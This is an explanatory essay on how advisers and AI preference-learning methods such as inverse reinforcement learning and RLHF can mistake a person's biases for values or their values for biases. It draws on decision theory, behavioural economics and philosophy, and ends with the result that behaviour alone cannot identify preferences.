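# The asymmetric costs of confusing human mistakes with human preferences

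## Two ways to confuse a bias with a value

Doctors, financial advisers, governments and, increasingly, AI systems act on behalf of other people, so they need some idea of what those people care about. Much of the evidence comes from what people choose, but people do not always choose what serves them. They put off saving for retirement, eat what they had resolved not to eat, and change their minds about a treatment when a doctor describes the same odds in different words. Anyone who acts for them has to decide which tendencies to correct and which to respect, and can err by respecting a bias or by correcting a value. It is an open question whether one error is safer than the other.

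Owain Evans, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an example in an interview published as *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018). Someone promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and cannot resist. Evans asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

On one reading, the choice comes from a bias, a systematic tendency that leads a person away from what they care about. This person cares about a tidy house and about keeping promises, but they gave up both for a well-timed invitation, this week and last. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. *What Are Biases, Anyway?* describes it as a bias that gives some short-term preferences extra weight against longer-term ones. On the other reading, the person is acting on a value, something they care about for its own sake and that counts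 towards how well their life goes. They like spontaneity and the company of friends, they don't mind leaving the house for later, and they would tell you so the next morning without embarrassment.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and on both readings the person ranked the party above mopping that night. The ranking might express a value, a bias or some of each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues along these lines that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a preference is never fundamental. The two readings differ on whether going to the party was a mistake, meaning a single choice that fails to serve the chooser's own values (what exactly qualifies is disputed). Whether a tendency expresses a value doesn't settle whether a single choice is a mistake, because someone who really does value spontaneity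 can still go to a party they should have skipped.

### The four cases

Suppose an assistant, human or software, manages this person's calendar and sees the next late invitation arrive. The assistant can treat the party habit as a value and serve it, or treat it as a bias and either work against it or ignore it. Setting mixed cases aside for now, the habit is in fact either a value or a bias, so there are four possibilities.

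| | The assistant treats the habit as a value | The assistant treats the habit as a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The habit is a value | Correct. The assistant passes on invitations and keeps evenings free, and the person lives as they want to. | Value-as-bias error. The assistant holds back invitations until the housework is done, and the person loses evenings that mattered to them. |
| The habit is a bias | Bias-as-value error. The assistant looks for more last-minute parties, and the person breaks more promises that they wanted to keep. | Correct. The assistant helps the person to keep the promise. |

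The bias-as-value error is to treat a bias as a value and therefore serve it. The value-as-bias error is to treat a value as a bias and therefore ignore or correct it.

A person's immediate reaction is a poor guide to whether a system has confused a bias with a value. Evans told Davey that people will want AI systems that notice when their users are making biased decisions and help them pursue their long-term preferences. Davey adds that such a system will have to make suggestions that look bad at first, such as a longer but calmer drive to a first date, which the anxious driver turns down. So a person may complain about a good correction just as they would if the system mistook one of their values for a bias, and they may not complain at all when the system indulges a bias.

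### How an AI system learns preferences

A human assistant draws on a lifetime of experience to make this kind of judgement, while an AI system has to learn it from data. In preference learning, researchers train the system to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or demonstrations. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a numerical score for how good it is for the person. A programmer can write this rule by hand for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to write one for a good evening or even for good scrambled eggs.

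One way around the problem is to learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, *optimal* behaviour, and they immediately had to deal with the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the method's largest published real-world application, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved the project's measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

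The other way is to ask people to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible, has three steps, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. People could rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the book's accompanying course that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to which of two answers the person chose. RLHF is now one of several training stages. It matters most where no answer is simply correct, as with tone or style, which is also where it is hardest to call a judgement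 mistaken.

Both methods observe behaviour, so they need a choice model to infer what people value. A choice model is an assumption about how a person's values lead to their behaviour, errors included. It also assumes which options the person had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison the set is the two items on the screen, but in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done, which nobody wrote down and which the designer may get wrong. If the partygoer had forgotten the promise, cleaning was not really one of their options, and the evening out is no evidence about whether they prefer going out to cleaning.

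The standard choice model describes people as noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its reward. With only two options this becomes

P(party) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of party − reward of cleaning)))

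β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows, their chance of picking the better option approaches 100 percent. With β at 1, they choose a party over cleaning about 73 percent of the time if the party is better by one unit, and about 95 percent of the time if it is better by three. Reward models for language models generally use the same curve.

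To learn from behaviour, the program runs the formula in reverse. Suppose the person goes out on eight such evenings out of ten. With β at 1, the difference in reward that best fits this record is about 1.4 units in favour of the party. A different β would change the size of that difference, but no β above zero would reverse it, so the program infers that the person prefers whatever they do more often. This choice model therefore leads the program to serve the party habit whether the habit is a value or a bias. If it is a bias, more evenings of data only make the wrong answer look more certain. The model treats the two evenings at home as noise, although they may be when the person did what they cared about.

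Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) raised this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. They built a richer choice model that allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which it represents as a discount that gives a nearby treat more weight than a better one further off. They gave it three short episodes in which a simulated agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation inferred that the agent prefers doughnuts and had to treat one episode as noise. The richer model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

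That is a real improvement if the agent is weak-willed, though 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss. A choice model that includes temptation can also lead us to attribute a choice to temptation when the agent simply likes the option. Allowing for bias makes it possible to avoid the first error, but it also makes the second much easier to commit.

### How often, and at what cost

The error an adviser makes more often can be the less harmful of the two.

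Suppose a hundred people have the party habit. For seventy of them it is a bias they would be glad to lose, and the other thirty live that way on purpose. An adviser who cannot tell them apart and wants to make as few errors as possible will correct all hundred and be wrong about thirty. But suppose overriding a value does four times as much damage as indulging a bias, so each overridden value counts as 4 and each indulged bias as 1. Correcting everyone then does 30 × 4 = 120 units of damage, while leaving everyone alone does only 70 × 1 = 70, even though it makes more than twice as many errors.

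The general rule takes only a few lines. Let p be the probability that the tendency is a bias, B the cost of a bias-as-value error and V the cost of a value-as-bias error, with each cost measured against handling the same case correctly. If the adviser treats the tendency as a bias, they go wrong only when it is a value, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)V. If they treat it as a value, they go wrong only when it is a bias, and the expected cost is pB. Treating it as a bias is the better bet when

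(1 − p)V < pB

V < p(V + B)

p > V / (V + B)

If V is four times B, the threshold is 0.8. The adviser should correct the tendency only if they are more than 80 percent sure that it is a bias, so seventy people in a hundred is not enough. The threshold depends only on the ratio of V to B. If they are equal, it is 0.5, and the adviser can choose the more likely reading. If V is a quarter of B, it is 0.2, and the adviser should sometimes correct a tendency that is probably a value. If we take 0.59 as the probability that the simulated agent's doughnut habit is a bias, an adviser who thinks the two errors are equally bad should steer the agent to the café, and one who thinks V is four times B should leave it alone.

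The same arithmetic appears in a medical model of when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the classic version, developed by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It considers four outcomes (treated or untreated, with the disease or without it). Under the model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This threshold equals H/(H + B), which is the rule above with disease in place of bias and treatment in place of correction. Doctors have not widely adopted the model because its thresholds tend to look implausibly far from the ones they act on. But their own intuitive thresholds do vary widely between illnesses. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds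 in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the probability and the costs must be independent of each other. In medicine, this condition fails when doctors define a disease by the outcomes that the treatment is meant to prevent, because those outcomes then count twice. The same thing happens here if someone calls a tendency a bias *because* it is costly. The cost then raises both p and B, which makes the case for correction look stronger than it is.

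Even with a high threshold, value-as-bias errors can be more common than the other kind. If every case that reaches the adviser has a 90 percent chance of being a bias, an adviser with a threshold of 0.8 corrects all of them, and every error they make, about one case in ten, is a value-as-bias error. The threshold keeps down the total expected cost, but the mix of errors depends on which cases arise and how well the adviser can tell them apart. The rule also assumes that the adviser must act now and either correct the person fully or not at all, when in practice they could often ask.

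Some AI researchers already use a threshold of this sort. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF normally holds β fixed, as if people's errors were uniform random noise, when real judgements go wrong in systematic ways. They have a language model estimate how likely it is that a comparison reflects a cognitive bias. As that estimate rises past a threshold, β falls towards zero and the comparison counts for less in training. They set the threshold by searching for the value that best separates biased answers from correct ones, without weighing how much harm each kind of error does. This is reasonable for their data, which consists of questions with a known or designated best answer. For instance, a woman cannot be more likely to be a bank teller *and* a feminist than to be a bank teller. The party example has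 no known best answer, and a comparison that the method wrongly sets aside could be the only evidence of something the person cares about.

An adviser can apply the rule once they have V and B, but the rule doesn't determine how large either one is. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on how an AI system might put together a person's preferences, admits in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* that he fears losing a valid preference more than promoting a bias. Anyone who shares that fear thinks V is larger and should want a threshold above one half, perhaps far above it. A government setting a cigarette tax might think B is larger. Is V usually larger than B, and if so, why?

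## What makes a choice a mistake

We can't judge the harm of overriding a value or indulging a bias until we decide which choices are mistakes. So far, this report has defined a mistake as a choice that fails to serve the chooser's own values, but an adviser who is still trying to learn those values can't apply that definition. Looking for something easier to check, economists and philosophers variously define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with the person's other choices, departs from their true preferences, rests on a misunderstanding, or is one they would disown on reflection. Drinking bleach from a lemonade bottle is a mistake under all of these definitions, but they lead to different answers about the party.

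### Conflicting choices and true preferences

An adviser who has only a record of someone's choices can search it for contradictions. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a famous one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72 percent chose the first. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first, although the programmes were the same. The wording is a frame, a feature of the situation that changes what people choose but not what the options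 are. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the subjects would have contradicted themselves had they answered both versions.

We can't tell from that which of the two answers was the mistake, or perhaps even whether there was one. The economist Douglas Bernheim, who in 2016 proposed a general framework for judging welfare when choices are inconsistent, doubts that people have a ready-made ranking of outcomes. He thinks they weigh the different sides of an experience against each other only when they have to choose, and that the weights can depend on what the situation brings to mind. For example, someone ordering next week's lunch may choose differently at 1 pm, just after a meal, than at 4 pm, when they are hungry, and it is hard to say which choice is wrong.

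Consistent choices can also be mistakes. Bernheim's favourite example is American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic there comes from the right. They look left every time, so their choices are consistent, but some of them die as a result.

According to Bernheim, most studies define a mistake, usually implicitly, as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. This is close to the word's ordinary meaning, but it can quickly become circular, because we identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences and infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim imagines an economist who learns that Norman never orders salad and theorises that he really prefers it but orders other food out of habit. No lunch Norman orders could refute this theory. Bernheim therefore asks for at least one setting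 in which the habit doesn't control Norman's choice and he does choose salad. Without one, he suspects that the theorist has simply invented the "true preference".

One way to break the circle is to describe the conditions under which people's choices reveal what they truly prefer. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue that governments may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to refuse, once described these as the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. An adviser can check whether the partygoer had the relevant information, such as remembering the promise, without knowing their preferences. But to know whether they lacked self-control when they left for the party, the adviser would already have to know that they truly preferred to stay and clean.

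### Misunderstandings

Bernheim's own definition keeps only the part about information. It builds on a distinction between direct judgements, which concern things a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect judgements, which concern the means of getting them.

In his example, a woman called Norma can take one of two boxes whose lids are shut. The red box has apples in it and the yellow box has pears. Norma looked inside both earlier, but she misremembers and thinks there are bananas in the yellow one. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box. Her direct judgement, about fruit, is sound, but her indirect judgement, about boxes, is mistaken, so someone choosing on her behalf should ignore her choice and give her the red box.

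On this account, a mistake has to meet two conditions. First, the person's picture of the options and their outcomes must be inconsistent with the information available to them, which Bernheim calls characterization failure. Second, there must be another option that they would choose over this one in a setting where they understood the situation. The first condition alone isn't enough, because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears better than apples, the yellow box would be the right choice for her even though it contains no bananas.

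The visitor to London meets both conditions. He thinks the road is clear, and he would have waited if he had seen the bus. Bernheim is willing to bet that a pedestrian he pulls back will thank him rather than complain about being kept from acting on a preference.

An adviser can gather evidence about what someone believes without first knowing what they want. Norma could tell us what she thinks is in the boxes. Regret is weaker evidence, because if she opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may just have changed her mind. It is more informative if she says she had forgotten about the pears, since that tells us where she went wrong.

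The same method works for less obvious errors. Suppose we offer Norman two investments. One invests $10 at 6 percent a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. The first grows to $23.97, so the two pay the same to within a few cents. But suppose Norman would pay at most $14 for the first and $18 for the second. The description then affects him, though perhaps only because the two versions draw his attention to different things. If he also fails a test on compound interest, we have a reason to trust the $18 and disregard the $14. Bernheim would then say that Norman can lose up to $4 of value by turning down the compound version at a price just above $14.

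Bernheim therefore argues that behavioural economics has shown that people make poor indirect judgements, but has never shown that anyone makes a poor direct one. In his view, an expert who complains that people like something too much is either pointing to a misunderstanding or disagreeing with them about what makes a good life, and the expert has no special authority on what makes a good life.

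This would mean that many supposed mistakes are not mistakes. If the partygoer remembered the promise and knew what the kitchen would look like in the morning, then going out was not a mistake, even if it looks weak-willed. Bernheim does count some addictive behaviour as mistaken, because addictive substances disrupt a dopamine system in the brain that learns which cues predict a reward. The system then exaggerates the connection between cue and reward, so he regards a choice made amid those cues as a misunderstanding. He does not think this argument applies to everyone who finds it hard to wait.

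The weak point is the line between direct and indirect judgements, which moves depending on what we think the person ultimately wants. If Norma wants satisfaction rather than fruit, then even choosing an apple is an indirect judgement, and she could be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Similarly, people who buy a house far from work may misjudge how they will feel about the commute. Bernheim thinks experience largely prevents such errors with familiar things like apples and pears. But somebody could argue that the partygoer wants, above all, to be a person others can rely on, and has never understood how each broken promise undermines that. We need to know the partygoer's goal to tell whether they misunderstood how to achieve it, and Bernheim concedes that we will probably have to rely partly on asking people what they care about.

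### Choices that people disown

If we are going to ask people anyway, we could ask them about the choice itself, and count it as a mistake if they would take it back after thinking it over. This definition can include weakness of will, where the person understood everything at the time but later wishes they had chosen differently.

Whether people call a choice a mistake depends a great deal on when we ask them. Bernheim objects that relying on regret arbitrarily favours the person's view afterwards over their view beforehand. A partygoer with a headache is not obviously a better judge of the evening than the same person was before going out. We want a considered judgement from someone who can see the choice and the case against it at the same time.

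Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment to collect such verdicts. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules for making choices, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it applied to their choice or to make the choice themselves, knowing that their payment might depend on it. Between 82 and 90 percent accepted each of the six. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, to check that subjects were not just agreeing with everything. Only about 11 percent accepted those.

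Subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Many of these choices came from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Subjects who had accepted a rule were no less likely to break it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had declined it, a gap that could easily be chance.

Finally, the subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to their own choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table gives the results for the standard rules combined, for four of them separately and for the opposite rules. A small remainder did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

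| Rule that the subject accepted and then broke | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance: a lottery with better chances at every prize level is chosen | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
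| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistaken lottery choices and the 13 percent as mistaken endorsements of a rule. Their result is good evidence that people sometimes break rules they want to follow. Someone who picks the black lottery from a set of three and the grey one from a set of two, then immediately fixes the inconsistency when shown both choices, was probably not expressing a deep preference.

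The 37 percent who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it are harder to interpret. Some may have been tired. Subjects left 31 percent of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 percent at the last. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, which produced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent. Others may think that a good rule can have exceptions.

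A revision can also reflect what the experimenter showed the subjects. They saw a rule they had accepted and an explanation of how they had broken it, but no explanation of why anyone might want to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included opposite rules, which they had designed to be unappealing, and subjects changed their choices to fit these rules in a fifth of the conflicts with them. The relevant test is therefore whether people revise their choices to fit the sensible rules more often than the unappealing ones. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that people clearly do so for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Their new experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people, confirmed the result, though the effect was smaller. They suspect that people struggle to recognise violations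 of the more complex rules even after an explanation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think that the original design made the rules look too good. They removed the opposite rules, let all subjects revise whether or not they had accepted a rule, and displayed the lotteries so that people could see a reason for breaking a rule. In one pair, the first lottery pays nothing 38 percent of the time, €9 42 percent of the time and €30 20 percent of the time. The second has the same chance of €30 but pays nothing 42 percent of the time and €9 38 percent of the time. Going by the odds alone, the first is better. But a single random number decides both payoffs, and in one draw out of five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who would hate that outcome might choose the second deliberately.

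In this version, subjects accepted the four rules 61 percent of the time on average. About a quarter of the 948 patterns of behaviour (four rules for each of 237 people) were violations with a clear interpretation. Of these, 30 percent were mistakes, meaning the person endorsed the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and 70 percent were intentional, meaning the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. The two experiments used different lotteries and counted differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, whether people disown a choice seems to depend a good deal on which considerations they are shown when they reflect, and somebody has to choose those considerations.

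### Several kinds of bias

There may be no single test for whether a choice is a mistake. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that people use the word "bias" for several different things. Some biases come from limited computation, when people work out only the consequences of a decision that they have time to consider. Prejudices are reactions that are more like preferences, though the person doesn't endorse them and would rather be rid of them. Weakness of will only changes how much weight a person gives to things they do care about.

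The definitions work better for some of these mistakes than for others. Bernheim's test works well for limited computation, since a person who has missed a consequence has misunderstood the options. But it can miss prejudice, because an employer who recoils from an applicant's accent may know every relevant fact about the applicant. Reflection catches the prejudice if the employer is ashamed of it, but it may not catch a failure of computation, because a saver who cannot follow compound interest can think about the choice at length and still stand by it. For weakness of will, the best clue is often a conflict between choices, as when someone throws away their cigarettes in the morning and buys a new packet at night. Even then, we have to decide which choice reflects the person's preference.

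Armstrong adds that our preferences contradict each other, so combining them into a single consistent ranking means sacrificing some, including some that we endorse. The sacrificed preferences will then pull us away from the ranking and look like biases, although they were originally among our values. This is one reason well-informed people can disagree about the same tendency, as they do about the following four.

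### Attachment to what exists

People tend to prefer the way things are. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent chose to keep what they had and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. It is unlikely that most customers already happened to have the service that suited them.

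Bostrom and Ord propose a test for cases like this, which they developed for debates about technologies that would raise human intelligence. We ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would make things worse overall whether lowering it would make things better. Most people will say no. They must then believe that human intelligence is already at or near the best level, and they should be able to say why, because few of the possible levels are that good. If they can't, we should suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present level. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* uses the same reasoning to argue that people who oppose longer human lives should either welcome shorter ones or explain what is special about the current lifespan.

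The test only shifts the burden of proof. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) lists several good ways to meet that burden. America might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because switching is expensive. Someone satisfied with one kind of computer may reasonably not want to risk switching to another.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Someone who values a particular painting, college or friendship cares about that thing itself, not only about how much value it has. On this view, a person can refuse a change in either direction without believing that the present state is the best possible one, because either change would destroy something they value. If a different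 painting had been hanging there all along, they would have had the same reason to keep that one.

Nebel argues that such a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. He also argues that more information will not always remove people's preference for the status quo, because often no missing fact would change their minds. We could remove the preference by insisting that they choose without knowing which option is the status quo, but we would then be assuming that this information is irrelevant, which is what the two sides disagree about.

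A blog post called *Against Conservatism About Value* replies that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias turned into a theory. That should make us more suspicious of the principle, especially since it is so convenient. But a psychological explanation of why we value something is not in itself a reason to stop valuing it, since otherwise we would have to stop valuing friendship too. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for the status quo, and they allow that people in a well-known experiment who refused to exchange a mug they had just received may have grown fond of it, which need not be irrational. Cohen's argument requires an existing thing that is worth cherishing, so it has some force for an old college but very little for a schedule of power cuts.

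### The Allais choices

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that posed a problem for the theory of rational decision. The American statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, answered them as Allais predicted and was unhappy about it. In Savage's version, each gamble is a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
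|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because the chances of winning are similar and D's prize is five times as large. If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. The choice therefore matters only for the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. So someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. This is the independence rule from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

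The standard theory of expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, leads to the same verdict. Write u for the value of an outcome. Preferring A to B means that

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring D to C means the exact reverse. No way of valuing the money makes both choices come out right. When Savage arranged the gambles by ticket number, he changed his mind about C and D and wrote, in words that Nielsen and Rehbeck place at the head of their article, "I have corrected an error."

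The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that there may have been no error to correct. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a person can reasonably care about the shape of a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is, and not just about the average over its outcomes. Her theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of improvements that are not certain. If $0 is worth 0 to this person, $500,000 is worth 1 and $2,500,000 is worth 2, then

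A = 1

B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The person prefers A to B and D to C. Both choices follow from a single, stable attitude to risk, with no confusion about the tickets. If r(p) were equal to p, the same person would maximise expected utility and choose B and D.

Savage and Buchak both read the table correctly, but Savage thinks that what might have happened on the other tickets can't matter once we know which ticket came up. Buchak replies that nobody knows this when they choose, and that turning a certainty into a risk is a real loss to someone who values certainty.

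The experiments do not clearly support Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated their test of independence online with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 percent of the time and dropped the rule 24 percent of the time. For the *opposite* of independence, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. We would not expect this if breaking the rule were a slip that careful thinkers notice. Similarly, in 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave a small group of people the arguments for and against the rule, and few changed their answers. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the finding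 with real incentives.

### The far future

Many people care less about a benefit or harm the further off it is. Some of this is sensible, because the future is uncertain, and people may be richer by then and need an extra dollar less. The dispute is about the rest, which economists call pure time preference. Even at 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths in a hundred years.

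Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting later pleasures was indefensible and came from a weak imagination. His case is strong. A toothache in thirty years will hurt as much as one tomorrow, but people neglect the later one because they can't picture it.

Caring less about the future may not always be a mistake. Derek Parfit pointed out that the memories, intentions and traits that connect a person to their later self weaken over the decades. If those connections are part of why we have a special concern for ourselves, it may be reasonable to care less about a distant self. Something similar may apply to other people. Parents care more about their children than about strangers, few think this a mistake, and our descendants in the year 2500 are closer to strangers. But this supports caring less about people with whom we have weaker ties, including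 strangers alive today, rather than caring less about later dates as such.

Bernheim suspects economists of taking sides between a person's plans and actions. When people's plans favour the future and their actions favour the present, economists tend to assume that the plans express what people really want, and call the rest "present bias". He wonders whether these economists are "successful workaholics" who believe that everyone else should be more like them. We could just as well say, he argues, that people find happiness in the moment and think too much when they plan. Many cultures praise living in the moment, and people on their deathbeds aren't supposed to wish they had spent more time at the office.

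Checking whether someone's choices conflict does not settle whether those choices are mistakes. Someone who discounts the future at a steady 3 percent a year will rank two dated benefits the same way whenever we ask, but Ramsey would still say that they are wrong. The answer seems to depend on whether failing to imagine an outcome vividly means failing to understand it. If it does, much of our neglect of the future is a misunderstanding in Bernheim's sense. If knowing the facts is enough for understanding, that neglect is a direct judgement, and we should respect it.

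### Harming one person to save several

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful result of doing nothing to a less harmful result of acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills ten in every ten thousand children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but sometimes kills children. Many refused vaccines that would have killed fewer than ten in ten thousand. This is easy to recognize as a mistake because the same child faces either the risk from the disease or the smaller risk from the vaccine, and a parent who wants the child to live should choose the smaller one. A parent who refuses the vaccine for fear of causing the death exposes the child to a greater risk to spare their own feelings.

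Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, even though they know more people would live. We could call this omission bias too, but many philosophers attribute it to a moral constraint, a limit on what we may do to a person even to bring about a better result. The five patients would benefit from the visitor's death, and the visitor would get nothing in return. Bostrom and Ord allow for such constraints. In describing omission bias, they mention cases where presumably no moral constraint applies, and they set constraints aside when they discuss the consequences of enhancing intelligence.

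Critics of constraints reasonably ask why, if killing is so terrible, I should refuse to kill one person when that is the only way to stop someone else from killing five. A person who minded killings as such would want fewer of them. The refusal starts to look like squeamishness about doing the killing oneself, which evolution or upbringing could easily explain. Defenders answer that a constraint limits what I may do to a person and is not a goal to promote. On their view, the one person's claim against me doesn't weaken because other people are in danger.

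Such refusals are not all alike. In the vaccine case, no one dies for someone else's benefit, so the best argument for a constraint doesn't apply, and explaining the numbers might change a parent's mind. An adviser who learned from that case that people overrate the harm they do by acting, and then "corrected" the surgeon, would be applying the same label to a different kind of refusal.

Some tendencies are mistakes by anyone's standard. The pedestrian, Norma and the saver who can't do compound interest are all missing a fact that would change what they do. But Savage and Buchak know what the gambles pay, and Ramsey and Parfit know that a later pain will hurt, and each pair still disagrees about what a reasonable person may care about. So an adviser can have two reasons to be unsure whether a tendency is a bias. The rule for weighing the two errors uses the probability p to represent this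 uncertainty. Advisers may not know enough about the person, and they can reduce that uncertainty by watching and asking. Or they may understand the tendency perfectly well but not know whether it is a mistake, in which case more data about the person may not help.

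## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

An adviser who is unsure whether the party habit is a bias cannot settle the question just by watching the person for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if the adviser knew what the person would do in every possible situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any values at all.

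### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, meaning an action for every situation. The planner represents everything between what people care about and what they do, including their reasoning, habits and all their biases. A choice model is a guess about p.

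Applying the planner p to the reward function R gives the person's behaviour, p(R). The adviser sees only that behaviour and has to infer both p and R from it, so every pair that produces it is a candidate.

The proof is short. Take any behaviour and any reward function R, however absurd. Suppose a planner returns this behaviour whatever reward function we give it. It then returns the behaviour for R too, so the planner and R together fit the behaviour.

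Counting the possibilities in a small case shows why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences. Suppose a person can either clean or go out, and that they clean on quiet evenings and go out when they get a late invitation. If all that matters is which action is better in each situation, there are four possible reward functions and four possible behaviours. A planner assigns one of the four behaviours to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For any given reward function, 64 of them produce the behaviour we saw. If we thought all the planners equally likely to begin with, seeing the behaviour gives us no reason to favour any reward function over another.

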